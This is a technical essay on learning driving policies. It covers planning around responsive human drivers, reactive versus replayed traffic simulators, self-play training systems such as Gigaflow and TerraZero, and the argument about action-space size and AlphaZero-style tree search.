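A chess program that always gives the same reply in the same position isn't random, even if its opponent can't predict that reply. Chaubard nevertheless calls even chess "stochastic and non-differentiable", because he doesn't know what his opponent will play. Four different properties are involved, each with a different remedy.

| Property | In the lane change | What helps |
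|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The planner can't tell whether this driver will brake | More data, or watching how the driver responds to a small move |
| Random | The same driver brakes on some days and not on others | Predicting probabilities |
| Adaptive | The driver brakes because the car edges over | Predictions that depend on the car's plan |
| Non-differentiable | The driver either brakes or doesn't | Averaging, or a method that needs no derivatives |

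Drivers can also change their habits over many encounters with automated cars. If they learn that these cars always yield, they may stop making room for them.

Averaged over drivers, the response to a merging car can be smooth even if each driver's response is abrupt. Suppose a driver brakes only if the merging car edges over by more than some threshold, and the thresholds are normally distributed across drivers, with a mean of 50 centimetres and a standard deviation of 20. For any one driver, the derivative of braking with respect to edging is zero except at the threshold. For a driver picked at random, the probability of braking is 16% if the car edges over by 30 centimetres, and each further centimetre adds about 1.2 percentage points. A planner can use that slope, but it should work with the probability of braking rather than the average gap of 12.7 metres, because no driver leaves a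 gap of that size.

A neural network trained to imitate drivers can output such probabilities, and a planner can backpropagate through it. Much simpler models can also capture part of drivers' behaviour. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) found that linear functions, whose derivatives are constant, could describe how people in a driving simulator accelerated around an automated car. But people responded significantly differently to a car that yielded, a car that didn't, and a car that responded to them, so a model fitted to one style of automated driving may be wrong for another.

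### Planning around a driver who responds

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the prediction depend on the car's plan. Let $x$ be the present state, $u_R$ the car's planned actions and $u_H$ the driver's. They assume that the driver responds to the plan by maximising a reward $R_H$:

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

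They estimate $R_H$ by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain how people drive. The car then chooses the plan that maximises its own reward $R_R$, taking the driver's response into account. The derivative of that reward has two terms:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{du_H^*}{du_R}$$

A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles ignores how they react to the car. Suppose the car edges over by $y$ metres and another driver brakes at $b$ metres per second squared, with reward $-b^2 - (2y - b)^2$. The first term represents the discomfort of braking, and the second represents the worry of braking too little. The driver maximises this reward by choosing $b = y$. If the car edges over by another 10 centimetres, the driver brakes harder by 0.1 metres per second squared, which widens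 the gap by another 45 centimetres after three seconds.

In one example from Sadigh and colleagues, a car merges behind another driver if it treats that driver as an obstacle, but merges ahead if it anticipates that the driver will brake. Although their planner was not programmed to signal, it also had the car back up slightly at a junction, which gets the other driver to go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to drivers whose style is unknown. The car inches forward to see how the other driver reacts, which worked significantly better than only watching.

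The driver may also be predicting the car, which is predicting the driver, and so on. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this regress with a leader-follower game, in which the car acts first and the driver responds. It also has each car consider its influence on only one human driver. This simplification is risky because a car that overestimates its influence may pull in front of someone who doesn't brake.

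*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) notes that the computation needed to solve the full game grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each car has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and the solver divides each variable into ten values, two cars have 100 million joint states and three have a trillion. Even a simplified model can be slow. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with a model in which the other driver responds optimally took about four times as long as planning with a naive prediction.

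### Manoeuvres that nobody recorded

Another approach, *conditional prediction*, trains a neural network on recorded traffic and gives it the car's candidate plan as an extra input. The network learns which responses usually accompany each plan, which may differ from the responses the plan would cause.

Suppose a data set contains 300 lane changes. In 290 of them, the driver behind had already started to slow down before the other car moved over. In the remaining ten, the car forced its way in, and the driver braked in four. The driver slowed in 294 of 300 cases, or 98%. A network that learned this figure would predict that merging nearly always makes people brake, when the correct figure for a driver who hasn't slowed down is closer to 40%. A network that takes the driver's recent speed as an input could separate the two situations, but it would have only ten examples of the one that matters.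 Backpropagation would still work, but it would give the planner a wrong slope with no sign of the error.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how well learned traffic models cope when a car departs from its recorded behavior. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the car turns a different way, shifts sideways or changes speed, so that other drivers have to react. They counted the collisions with the car that were the simulated drivers' fault.

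| Traffic model | Collisions per scenario, model moves every car | Collisions per scenario, car goes its own way |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| Replayed recording | – | 0.983 |

SMART and CATK generate movements one piece at a time, as a language model generates words. They fit the recordings closely, but their collisions rose more than tenfold when the self-driving car moved independently of them. Part of the rise comes from no longer controlling the car, because a model that controls all road users can coordinate them. Fitting the recordings better also didn't guarantee better reactions. MTR's predictions were less accurate than CTG's, with an average error of 2.5 metres against 1.9, but it caused less than a quarter as many collisions.

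All the learned models still did far better than replayed traffic, so they have learned something about reacting. Zhang and colleagues chose situations with conflicts, so the collision rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

### When the other drivers are learning too

A model-free learner doesn't have to predict these responses, but like Chaubard's drone, it has trouble if the others change their habits. The same action in the same state then has different results, a problem called *non-stationarity*.

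Suppose two cars meet repeatedly where two lanes become one, and each either pushes ahead or yields. A car that pushes gets 1 point if the other yields, but both lose 10 if both push. A car that yields gets 0 if the other pushes, and both lose 1 if both yield and waste time. If the other car pushes with probability $q$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{push: } 1 - 11q \qquad\qquad \text{yield: } q - 1$$

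Pushing is better for the learner if the probability $q$ that the other car pushes is below one sixth. If the other car pushes in 10% of encounters, the learner's expected reward is −0.1 for pushing and −0.9 for yielding. If the other car then learns to push in 30% of encounters, the expected reward falls to −2.3 for pushing and rises to −0.7 for yielding. The learner now has to switch to yielding, which in turn changes the problem for the other car.

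Recordings of drivers, unlike recordings of a robot's leg, can go out of date because drivers' behavior can change. This non-stationarity makes old data misleading, so it affects learned models and soft actor-critic, which reuse old data, more than PPO.

More drivers can also make the policy gradient noisier. Suppose each of $n$ other drivers adds an independent random amount to the car's return, with average zero and variance $v$, whatever the car does. A zeroth-order sample for a single action multiplies the whole return by $w/\sigma^2$, where $w$ is the action noise and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The other drivers therefore add

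$$\frac{nv}{\sigma^2}$$

to its variance, and twenty of them add twenty times as much noise as one. A critic that observes the other cars can predict and subtract some of it. In traffic, usually only a few nearby cars affect the reward, so the relevant $n$ may be small even in a busy city.

### Policy gradients without the Markov assumption

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) concluded that other drivers are a reason to prefer policy gradients over learned dynamics, which is almost the opposite of Chaubard's conclusion.

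Their argument concerns the *Markov assumption*, that the present state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state. Another driver's next move may depend on something that happened ten seconds ago, or on an intention that no sensor can detect. Learned dynamics and value functions normally rely on the assumption. For the policy gradient, the probability of the next state can depend on the whole history:

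$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

This expression still doesn't contain the policy's parameters, so the gradient formula doesn't change as long as other drivers keep the same habits. A model can also avoid much of the problem by taking recent history as an input, as current traffic models do, so the argument against learned models is weaker than it looks.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were more worried about rare accidents. Suppose a rollout has an accident with probability $p$ and then scores $-r$, while all other rollouts score between −1 and 1. For the learner to prioritise avoiding accidents, $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$. The variance of the return is then about $pr^2$. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^{10}$, the standard deviation is about 316,000 points, far larger than any difference between accident-free rollouts. The learner would also need a billion rollouts, on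 average, to see one accident. Engineers can reduce this number by training on dangerous situations more often than they occur, but they first have to know what those situations are.

The proposed solution is to learn only part of the policy. A neural network chooses *desires*: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby car. A conventional planner then plans a path over the next second to fit these desires while obeying hard safety rules, such as staying on the road and away from the predicted positions of other cars.

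This again requires a model of other drivers, but over a much shorter time. After one second, a car braking at 1 metre per second squared is only 50 centimetres behind where it would have been at constant speed, compared with 4.5 metres after three seconds, so a crude prediction is off by less. The safety guarantee still depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

To reduce the remaining variance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split each decision into a series of smaller ones, such as whether to change lanes and then whether to push in or wait. The learner then has to assign credit over 20 to 30 steps instead of about 250. To deal with non-stationarity, they divide the simulated cars into two groups. One group learns while the other keeps a fixed policy, then the groups swap roles, and this continues for ten rounds. They demonstrated the system on a difficult merge from both sides of a road,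 but they used private software and didn't compare the system with other methods, so the demonstration doesn't show how much each part helps.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest traffic simulator is in effect a world model in which other drivers never react to the car under test. It replays recorded traffic, so every other car moves exactly as it did originally.

Suppose the merging car takes the 12-metre gap anyway and ends up in the middle, with 3.75 metres of road behind it, moving 3 metres per second slower than the traffic. A real driver behind it would probably brake, but the replayed car doesn't and hits it after 1.25 seconds. A policy trained on such collisions learns that other drivers never make room, and a planner that correctly predicts that people will brake scores badly.

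*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of other cars' reactions by running four driving systems through the same 656 episodes twice, with and without reactive traffic. In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path until something blocks it, then brakes.

| Episodes with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |
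| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all of the 195 collisions were rear-end, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Li and colleagues also say that replay undercounts the collisions a car causes itself, but the rise from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive traffic is within the statistical uncertainty. The four systems ranked the same in both tests, so replay distorted the reasons for failure more than the comparison between systems. The reactive traffic has not been tested for how closely it matches real drivers.

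Most reactive simulators, including this one, use the *intelligent driver model* (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $s^*$ the desired gap, which grows with speed. A car edging over from the next lane doesn't appear in the formula until the simulator counts it as the car ahead. IDM traffic therefore avoids many rear-end collisions but doesn't make room the way people do in a merge.

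*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with a neural network trained on recordings. The resulting traffic was more varied and statistically closer to the recordings, and fewer cars collided with the car under test. However, *ReactSim-Bench* found that matching recordings is weak evidence of realistic reactions.

A planner's score can change considerably with the choice of traffic. The table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. IDM controls the reactive traffic. The PDM-Closed scores come from *MDG* (2025) and the others from *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

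| Planner | Based on | Replayed | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PLUTO, without its refinement step | Imitation | 88.9 | 78.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| DriveMLP's network | Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| DriveMLP | PPO | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The imitation planners score 7 to 11 points lower when the traffic reacts. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that these planners rely on how other cars happened to move in the recordings, much as the network in the lane-change example wrongly treated a driver's earlier slowing as a response. Some of the drop may also come from IDM's rigid behaviour.

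DriveMLP loses only 4 points, although it was trained with PPO entirely in replayed traffic. Its reward depends on how closely the car follows the recorded driver's position and speed, and an episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road or strays too far. The policy learns to recover from its own small errors while staying where the replayed traffic is still realistic. Training in replay can therefore produce a good policy for ordinary driving, but with this reward the car can't learn to edge into a gap that the recorded driver didn't take.

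## Can a driving policy be learned without a model of other drivers?

A driving policy can be learned without a model of other drivers, at least in simulation. Several groups have trained one by *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive the other cars, and the best of these policies outscore hand-written and imitation planners on standard benchmarks. The policy never has to predict what another driver will do. But it needs traffic to practise in, and it adapts to how the other cars in that traffic drive, which may differ from how people drive.

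### How Gigaflow trains a driver

The best-known example is Gigaflow, the simulator and training system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025). It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight GPUs, each world with up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. One small network controls all of these road users. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds, which is 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

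Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a series of points on the map. The policy receives the shape of the nearby road, the traffic lights, its own speed and size, and the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users. It doesn't receive their goals or accelerations.

The reward has nine terms. Reaching a point earns 1, and a collision at $v$ metres per second earns

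$$-(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3, drawn separately for each road user. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point, no more than it gains by reaching one point on its route, and costs the most careful driver 4. Other terms concern comfort, staying in lane, reversing and red lights, and most of their weights are random too. The policy knows its own weights but not anybody else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose style it can't see. Gigaflow also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and has up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

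PPO trains the shared policy on everybody's experience. Section by section the mathematics is the same as for a walking robot, with one complication. When every car uses the parameters $\theta$, the exact gradient of car $i$'s return is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R^i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R^i \sum_j \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\Big]$$

where $o_t^j$ is what car $j$ observes. PPO keeps only the terms with $j = i$ and treats the other cars as part of the environment. Each update therefore improves the policy against traffic as it drives now, and the update then changes the traffic. Nothing guarantees that this process settles down.

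Most driving is uneventful, and the value function soon predicts it well. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage, which removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In shorter test runs without this filter, the policy also levelled off at a lower score on one benchmark.

With enough training, the policy learns to solve the merging problem that freezes a cautious planner. In one test, an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway. After 100 million training steps, the cars leave their lanes and crash. After 10 billion, cars from the farthest lane sometimes get through, and after 100 billion, all of them merge reliably.

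### What the engineers wrote by hand

Gigaflow trains its policy with a model-free algorithm, but in a simulator that engineers built. They wrote the vehicle physics using a standard set of equations called a bicycle model, with randomly varied steering and acceleration. They took eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of road from the driving simulator CARLA and stretched, sheared and mirrored them into 128 variants. They also wrote the traffic lights, the reward and a route-finder that gives the policy the distance from each nearby lane to its goal. The policy receives the positions of other vehicles directly, with some noise, and doesn't process camera images.

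Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not write or train a predictor of other drivers. Copies of the policy drive the other cars during training, and only the policy itself is used in testing, with one small exception. The nuPlan benchmark requires a planned path at each step, so they simulate the scene for 0.3 seconds, with copies of the policy driving the other cars, and submit the resulting path. This converts the policy's actions into the required format and doesn't compare alternative plans.

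The policy also has no fixed planning horizon. Gigaflow uses a discount factor of 0.999, which halves the weight of a reward for about every three and a half minutes it lies in the future. The policy changes its route when an obstruction appears 156 metres ahead.

### Benchmarks, and 17.5 years without an incident

One Gigaflow policy, with no training on any benchmark's data, beat the previous best results on all three.

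| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan val14, score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA longest6, score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
| CARLA LAV, score out of 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Waymax, scenarios with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

Waymax, Waymo's research simulator, starts from recorded traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 of the policy's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated driver swerved into the car or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

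In these tests, the recordings supply the starting positions, but in both nuPlan and Waymax the other cars then follow versions of the intelligent driver model. The paper therefore overstates the human role when it describes the tests as driving amid human participants. The results show that the policy can handle drivers it didn't encounter in training, but not how well it handles people who react to it.

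The figure of 17.5 years between incidents comes from a separate test in which all 50 cars in each world are copies of the policy, set to drive cautiously. The test removes the noise from the vehicle physics, uses CARLA's regular traffic lights, lets the policy act 15 times a second and makes every vehicle look 10 centimetres larger on each side. In this test, a car covers about 3 million kilometres before it hits something or leaves the road. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because American drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and unfamiliar drivers and must perceive the road for themselves. The simulated figure is good evidence that the copies coordinate with each other.

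### Do people share the conventions?

A driving policy can coordinate with copies of itself more easily than with people. In the merging game described earlier, if one car pushes ahead and the other yields, the first gets 1 point and the second gets 0. If both push, each loses 10, and if both yield, each loses 1. If all cars follow the rule that whoever is slightly ahead goes first, they average 0.5 points. The opposite rule, that whoever is slightly behind goes first, also averages 0.5, so the reward in self-play doesn't favor either rule.

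If a car that learned the second rule drives among people who follow the first, it and the other driver both push when the car is behind and both yield when it is ahead. The average score falls to −5.5, although the car scored perfectly in self-play.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using an approach close to Gigaflow's. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The reward contained nothing about yielding at those lines, so the policies learned their own way of taking turns.

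With the same policies, some cars also avoided the penalty for running red lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so these cars went round it through the oncoming lane. This shows how much a policy's behaviour depends on details of the reward. On the main CARLA benchmark, the policies scored about 30, against Gigaflow's 93. They were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had far less experience, between 57 and 630 years, so these results are weak evidence against Gigaflow itself.

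A small amount of human driving can correct some of these habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first fit a behaviour-cloning policy $\tau$ to recordings, then freeze it. They train a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play with PPO and add a penalty to its loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

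The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it is large when $\pi_\theta$ gives almost no probability to an action a person would often take. The average covers situations that the new policy gets into, including ones the recordings don't contain. The rest of the reward is deliberately simple, with 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

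The table gives results on 10,000 recorded scenarios that the policies had not seen. SMART is an imitation model of traffic.

| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed people | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
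| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data hardly helped. The remaining collisions were also milder. About 50 of the plain self-play policy's 213 at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of 62 for a policy trained with the penalty. However, a policy trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%.

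The usual explanation, that human data teaches human conventions, can't account for all of the improvement, because collisions among copies also fell. Some of the benefit probably comes from slowing down, since the plain policy finished its trips in an average of 38 steps, against 64 for policies with the penalty. The replayed people are also an imperfect test because they never react. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against replays had even fewer at-fault collisions in that test, 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse among copies of themselves.

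*SPACeR* (2025) uses a much larger model of human driving for the same purpose. On a measure of how closely simulated cars match recorded ones, its policies score 0.741, and those of TerraZero, a newer system trained purely by self-play, score 0.740. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR's policies are clearly closer, at 0.729 against 0.688. So self-play does have trouble learning conventions, but for cars, random driving styles and a detailed reward seem to fix much of the problem.

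### Does the other traffic have to be copies?

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) built TerraZero at Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company. TerraZero uses real city maps but no recorded driving. It fills the roads with copies of the policy, parked and crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and drivers who follow fixed rules. The rule-following drivers prevent the policy from relying on all other drivers behaving as it does.

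TerraZero's policy scores slightly higher than Gigaflow's on nuPlan. The difference is larger on InterPlan, a set of 80 scenarios made by adding accidents, roadworks and awkward lane changes to nuPlan scenes.

| Planner | Based on | nuPlan val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules and short simulations | 92.1 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 candidate paths | Rules and short simulations | 91.6 | 63.7 |
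| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
| CaRL | PPO | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | PPO with self-play | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | PPO with self-play and rule-based traffic | 94.2 | 70.9 |

PDM-Closed is a model-based planner that simulates a set of candidate paths, scores each for progress, comfort and safety, and follows the best. TerraZero, a model-free policy, beats it on both benchmarks, which is a serious counterexample to the claim that driving requires explicit prediction. However, PDM-Closed assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, so the result is weak evidence about planners with better predictions. TerraZero also has an advantage in these tests because the intelligent driver model, which controls the benchmark traffic, also controlled some of its training traffic.

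Self-play may not be necessary. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a single car with PPO amid the simulator's own traffic. It found that PPO got worse with larger batches when it used a popular reward made of many separate terms, and that a simpler reward fixed this. The car earns points for progress along its route, and infractions reduce those points or end the episode. After 500 million steps in nuPlan, a two-thousandth of Gigaflow's total, CaRL became the best learned planner on that benchmark at the time.

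*DriveZero* (2026) makes the comparison more directly. One version of its policy trained among recorded and rule-based cars, and another trained alongside up to ten copies of itself. Their average scores were about the same, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates. A benchmark with rule-based traffic can hardly measure how well a car negotiates with subtler drivers, so self-play might still matter on a real road. *SHRED* (2026) varies the traffic in a different way, giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate physics and rewards, whereas Gigaflow moves all of them as if they were vehicles of different sizes.

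### From exact positions to camera images

A real car doesn't receive a list of exact positions. Self-play training on images is possible in principle, but it needs a much larger network at each step, and PPO needs billions of steps.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, avoid most of this computation. They first train a small teacher by self-play for 25 billion steps, giving it exact positions as input. A larger student then drives every car in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws the world as plain boxes and strips from the driver's viewpoint. In each situation the student reaches, it learns to match what the teacher would have done over the next few seconds. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning on the images.

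In the last stage, Rowe and colleagues adapt the network from drawings to photographs. They pair real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same scene and train only the vision part of the network, so that the image and the drawing produce the same internal features. The part that chooses a path stays fixed. No stage trains the network to copy a human driver's path.

On HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets as photorealistic simulations, the self-play policy scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained by imitation. With a simpler network that outputs one path, the scores were 33.2 and 20.7. Training with only one student car in each scene gave 30.1, so the other learners contributed about 3 points of this 12.5-point gain. The imitation policy did better in the most hostile scenarios, apparently because it drove fast enough to escape cars trying to hit it. Its average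 collision speed was 5.3 metres per second, compared with 1.9 for the self-play policy.

Boxes and strips leave out debris, rain and glare, and the teacher can see vehicles that a camera can't. Rowe and colleagues expect the best real-world policies to combine self-play with human data. *Argus* (2026) already combines the two by training a policy on simple rendered views with a little human driving, then aligning it with real cameras. *TerraTransfer* (2026) instead starts with a policy trained in TerraZero and aligns it with a vision network.

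### World models as simulators

Companies have mostly used world models to generate scenes for training and testing rather than to plan on the road. A world model that generates scenes can run in a data centre and take minutes over each one, but a model used for planning has to predict the consequences of several actions while the car is moving.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, belongs to the first kind. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene or the weather and see how the driving software responds, including in situations Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. If the software fails, they can correct it before a real car faces the same situation.

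Wayve, a British self-driving company, has developed a similar series of models. GAIA-1, from 2023, generated driving video from earlier video, text and actions. GAIA-2 added several consistent camera views in 2025, and GAIA-3, released later that year, focused on safety testing. GAIA-3 can take a recorded drive and show what the cameras would have seen had the car followed a different path, with the rest of the scene unchanged. This is useful for testing vision and steering, but if the other cars keep to their recorded paths, they still don't react to what the tested car does, however realistic the images are.

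comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, goes further and trains its driving policy inside a learned simulator. The policy's own steering determines the next images, so it experiences its mistakes and learns to recover from them. The target path comes from the world model, which also sees where the recorded car ended up and works out how to get back there. The training is therefore closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. Once it is in the car, the policy runs without the simulator, under the supervision of a human driver.

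All three examples support using learned models in development, but none shows that a car must predict the future before each decision. If a model-free algorithm trained inside such a simulator, the accuracy of the simulated drivers would matter as much as it does in self-play.

### Gradients through a driving simulator

The physics of a car on dry tarmac is smooth enough to differentiate, and the Waymax simulator can compute the derivatives. In 2024, Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool used Waymax to train a controller with first-order gradients to follow recorded Waymo drives.

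If other drivers in the simulator follow recordings, the derivative of their motion with respect to the car's action is exactly zero, so the gradient contains no information about how they would react. Drivers simulated with the intelligent driver model do react, but their acceleration jumps when another car moves in front of them. Suppose a driver wants a 10-metre gap, has a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and follows a car 20 metres ahead. The model's gap term reduces the driver's acceleration by $(10/20)^2 = 0.25$ metres per second squared. If another car moves in 5 metres ahead, the simulator switches to that car and the reduction rises to $(10/5)^2 = 4$ metres per second squared. A derivative taken just before the switch does not include any of this increase.

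In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the policy. Each copy is a neural network, so a simulator could backpropagate through it, which can't be done with a human driver's brain. The resulting gradient would be exact for traffic made of copies, but only as good for human traffic as the copies are at imitating it.

### What drives the cars on the road now

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and its system predicts how other road users will behave. In December 2025, the company described a large foundation model that takes in sensor data, makes these predictions and generates paths for the car, which a separate layer then checks. Waymo trains smaller networks from this model to run in the car and also uses reinforcement learning in simulation. The system is therefore a hybrid that combines explicit predictions on the road with learned behaviour that builds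 on them.

Self-play is also in commercial use. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the company trains its autonomous lorries this way to prepare them for rare combinations of events, such as one driver hesitating on a slip road while another drifts out of lane. The company's account of its method isn't evidence of how safely the lorries drive.

Waymo has by far the most safety data. By its own figures, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than it estimates human drivers would have had on the same roads. In an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars. Waymo staff took part in both analyses, although insurance claims are harder for a company to define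 in its own favour.

These figures show that a system with explicit predictions can drive more safely than people in the cities where it operates. They can't show that the predictions are necessary, because the same cars also have lidar, detailed maps, remote assistance and years of engineering, and Waymo hasn't published crash rates for a version without the predictions. Gigaflow and TerraZero isolate the learning method well, but their policies have driven only in simulated traffic.

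## Does the size of the action space defeat model-free learning?

Methods that have to list every possible action fail when the action space is large, but most model-free methods in robotics don't do this. The computation they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of joints, not exponentially. Long tasks and poor exploration cause more trouble than the number of actions.

In the Y Combinator talk, Chaubard and Gupta count a car's actions by dividing the steering wheel into 365 angles and each pedal into 10 levels:

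$$365 \times 10 \times 10 = 36{,}500$$

A robot with 16 joints and 10 levels per joint has $10^{16}$ possible actions at each step, while Go has only about 361 per move. Some conclude from this that AlphaGo's way of looking ahead can't work for cars or robots.

The figure for the car is too high, because drivers rarely press both pedals at once. If the lowest level of each pedal means "off", only 19 pedal settings make sense, which leaves 6,935 actions. A bigger problem is that the count treats every action as a separate option, like a move in Go. Turning the wheel by 41 degrees does almost the same thing as turning it by 40, so trying one gives a good idea of what the other would do. Lillicrap and colleagues object to dividing actions into levels partly because it discards this information. They also point out how fast the count grows. Even three levels for each of seven joints give 2,187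 actions.

### What tree search costs

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through already examined positions until it reaches a new one. A neural network then estimates the new position's value and gives a probability for each possible next move. The program uses this estimate to update the average value of every move on the path. Tree search is model-based, so $10^{16}$ actions are first of all a problem for model-based planning.

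A search with 800 simulations needs about 800 network evaluations per move, because the program has already stored the network's output for the earlier positions on each path. Chaubard multiplies the 800 simulations by a depth of 30 to get 24,000, which is about 30 times too high. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes one evaluation at the end of each simulation. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, likewise gives a maximum of one call to each of MuZero's two functions per simulation.

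During training, these 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 in Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In matches, AlphaZero had a minute per move and searched 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million per move. Chaubard's example of a car waiting a minute to turn the wheel fits the match setting, but with the shorter searches used in training, AlphaZero already played well enough to learn from its own games.

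Chaubard also reasons that 800 simulations give each Go move about two tries, so a board with a million moves would need two million simulations. But AlphaZero doesn't divide its simulations evenly. In each position it follows the move with the highest value of

$$\bar v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{M}}{1 + m}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the move's average result so far, $p$ is the network's probability for it, $m$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $M$ is the total number of tries for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has run 800 simulations. A move with a probability of 0.5 and 400 tries gets a bonus of 0.035 from the second term. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets only 0.003, so the search will probably never try it. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations for both chess and Go, although a typical Go position has about ten times as many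 legal moves as a typical chess position.

A robot still has too many actions to list. Storing one four-byte probability for each of $10^{16}$ actions would take 40 petabytes, and the network would have to produce a new list for every state.

### Searching a sample of the actions

The search can instead consider a few actions drawn from the policy. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced this method as Sampled MuZero in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021). In Go, drawing 50 of the 362 possible moves (including a pass) at each position gave nearly the same playing strength as considering all of them, though they ran each setting only once.

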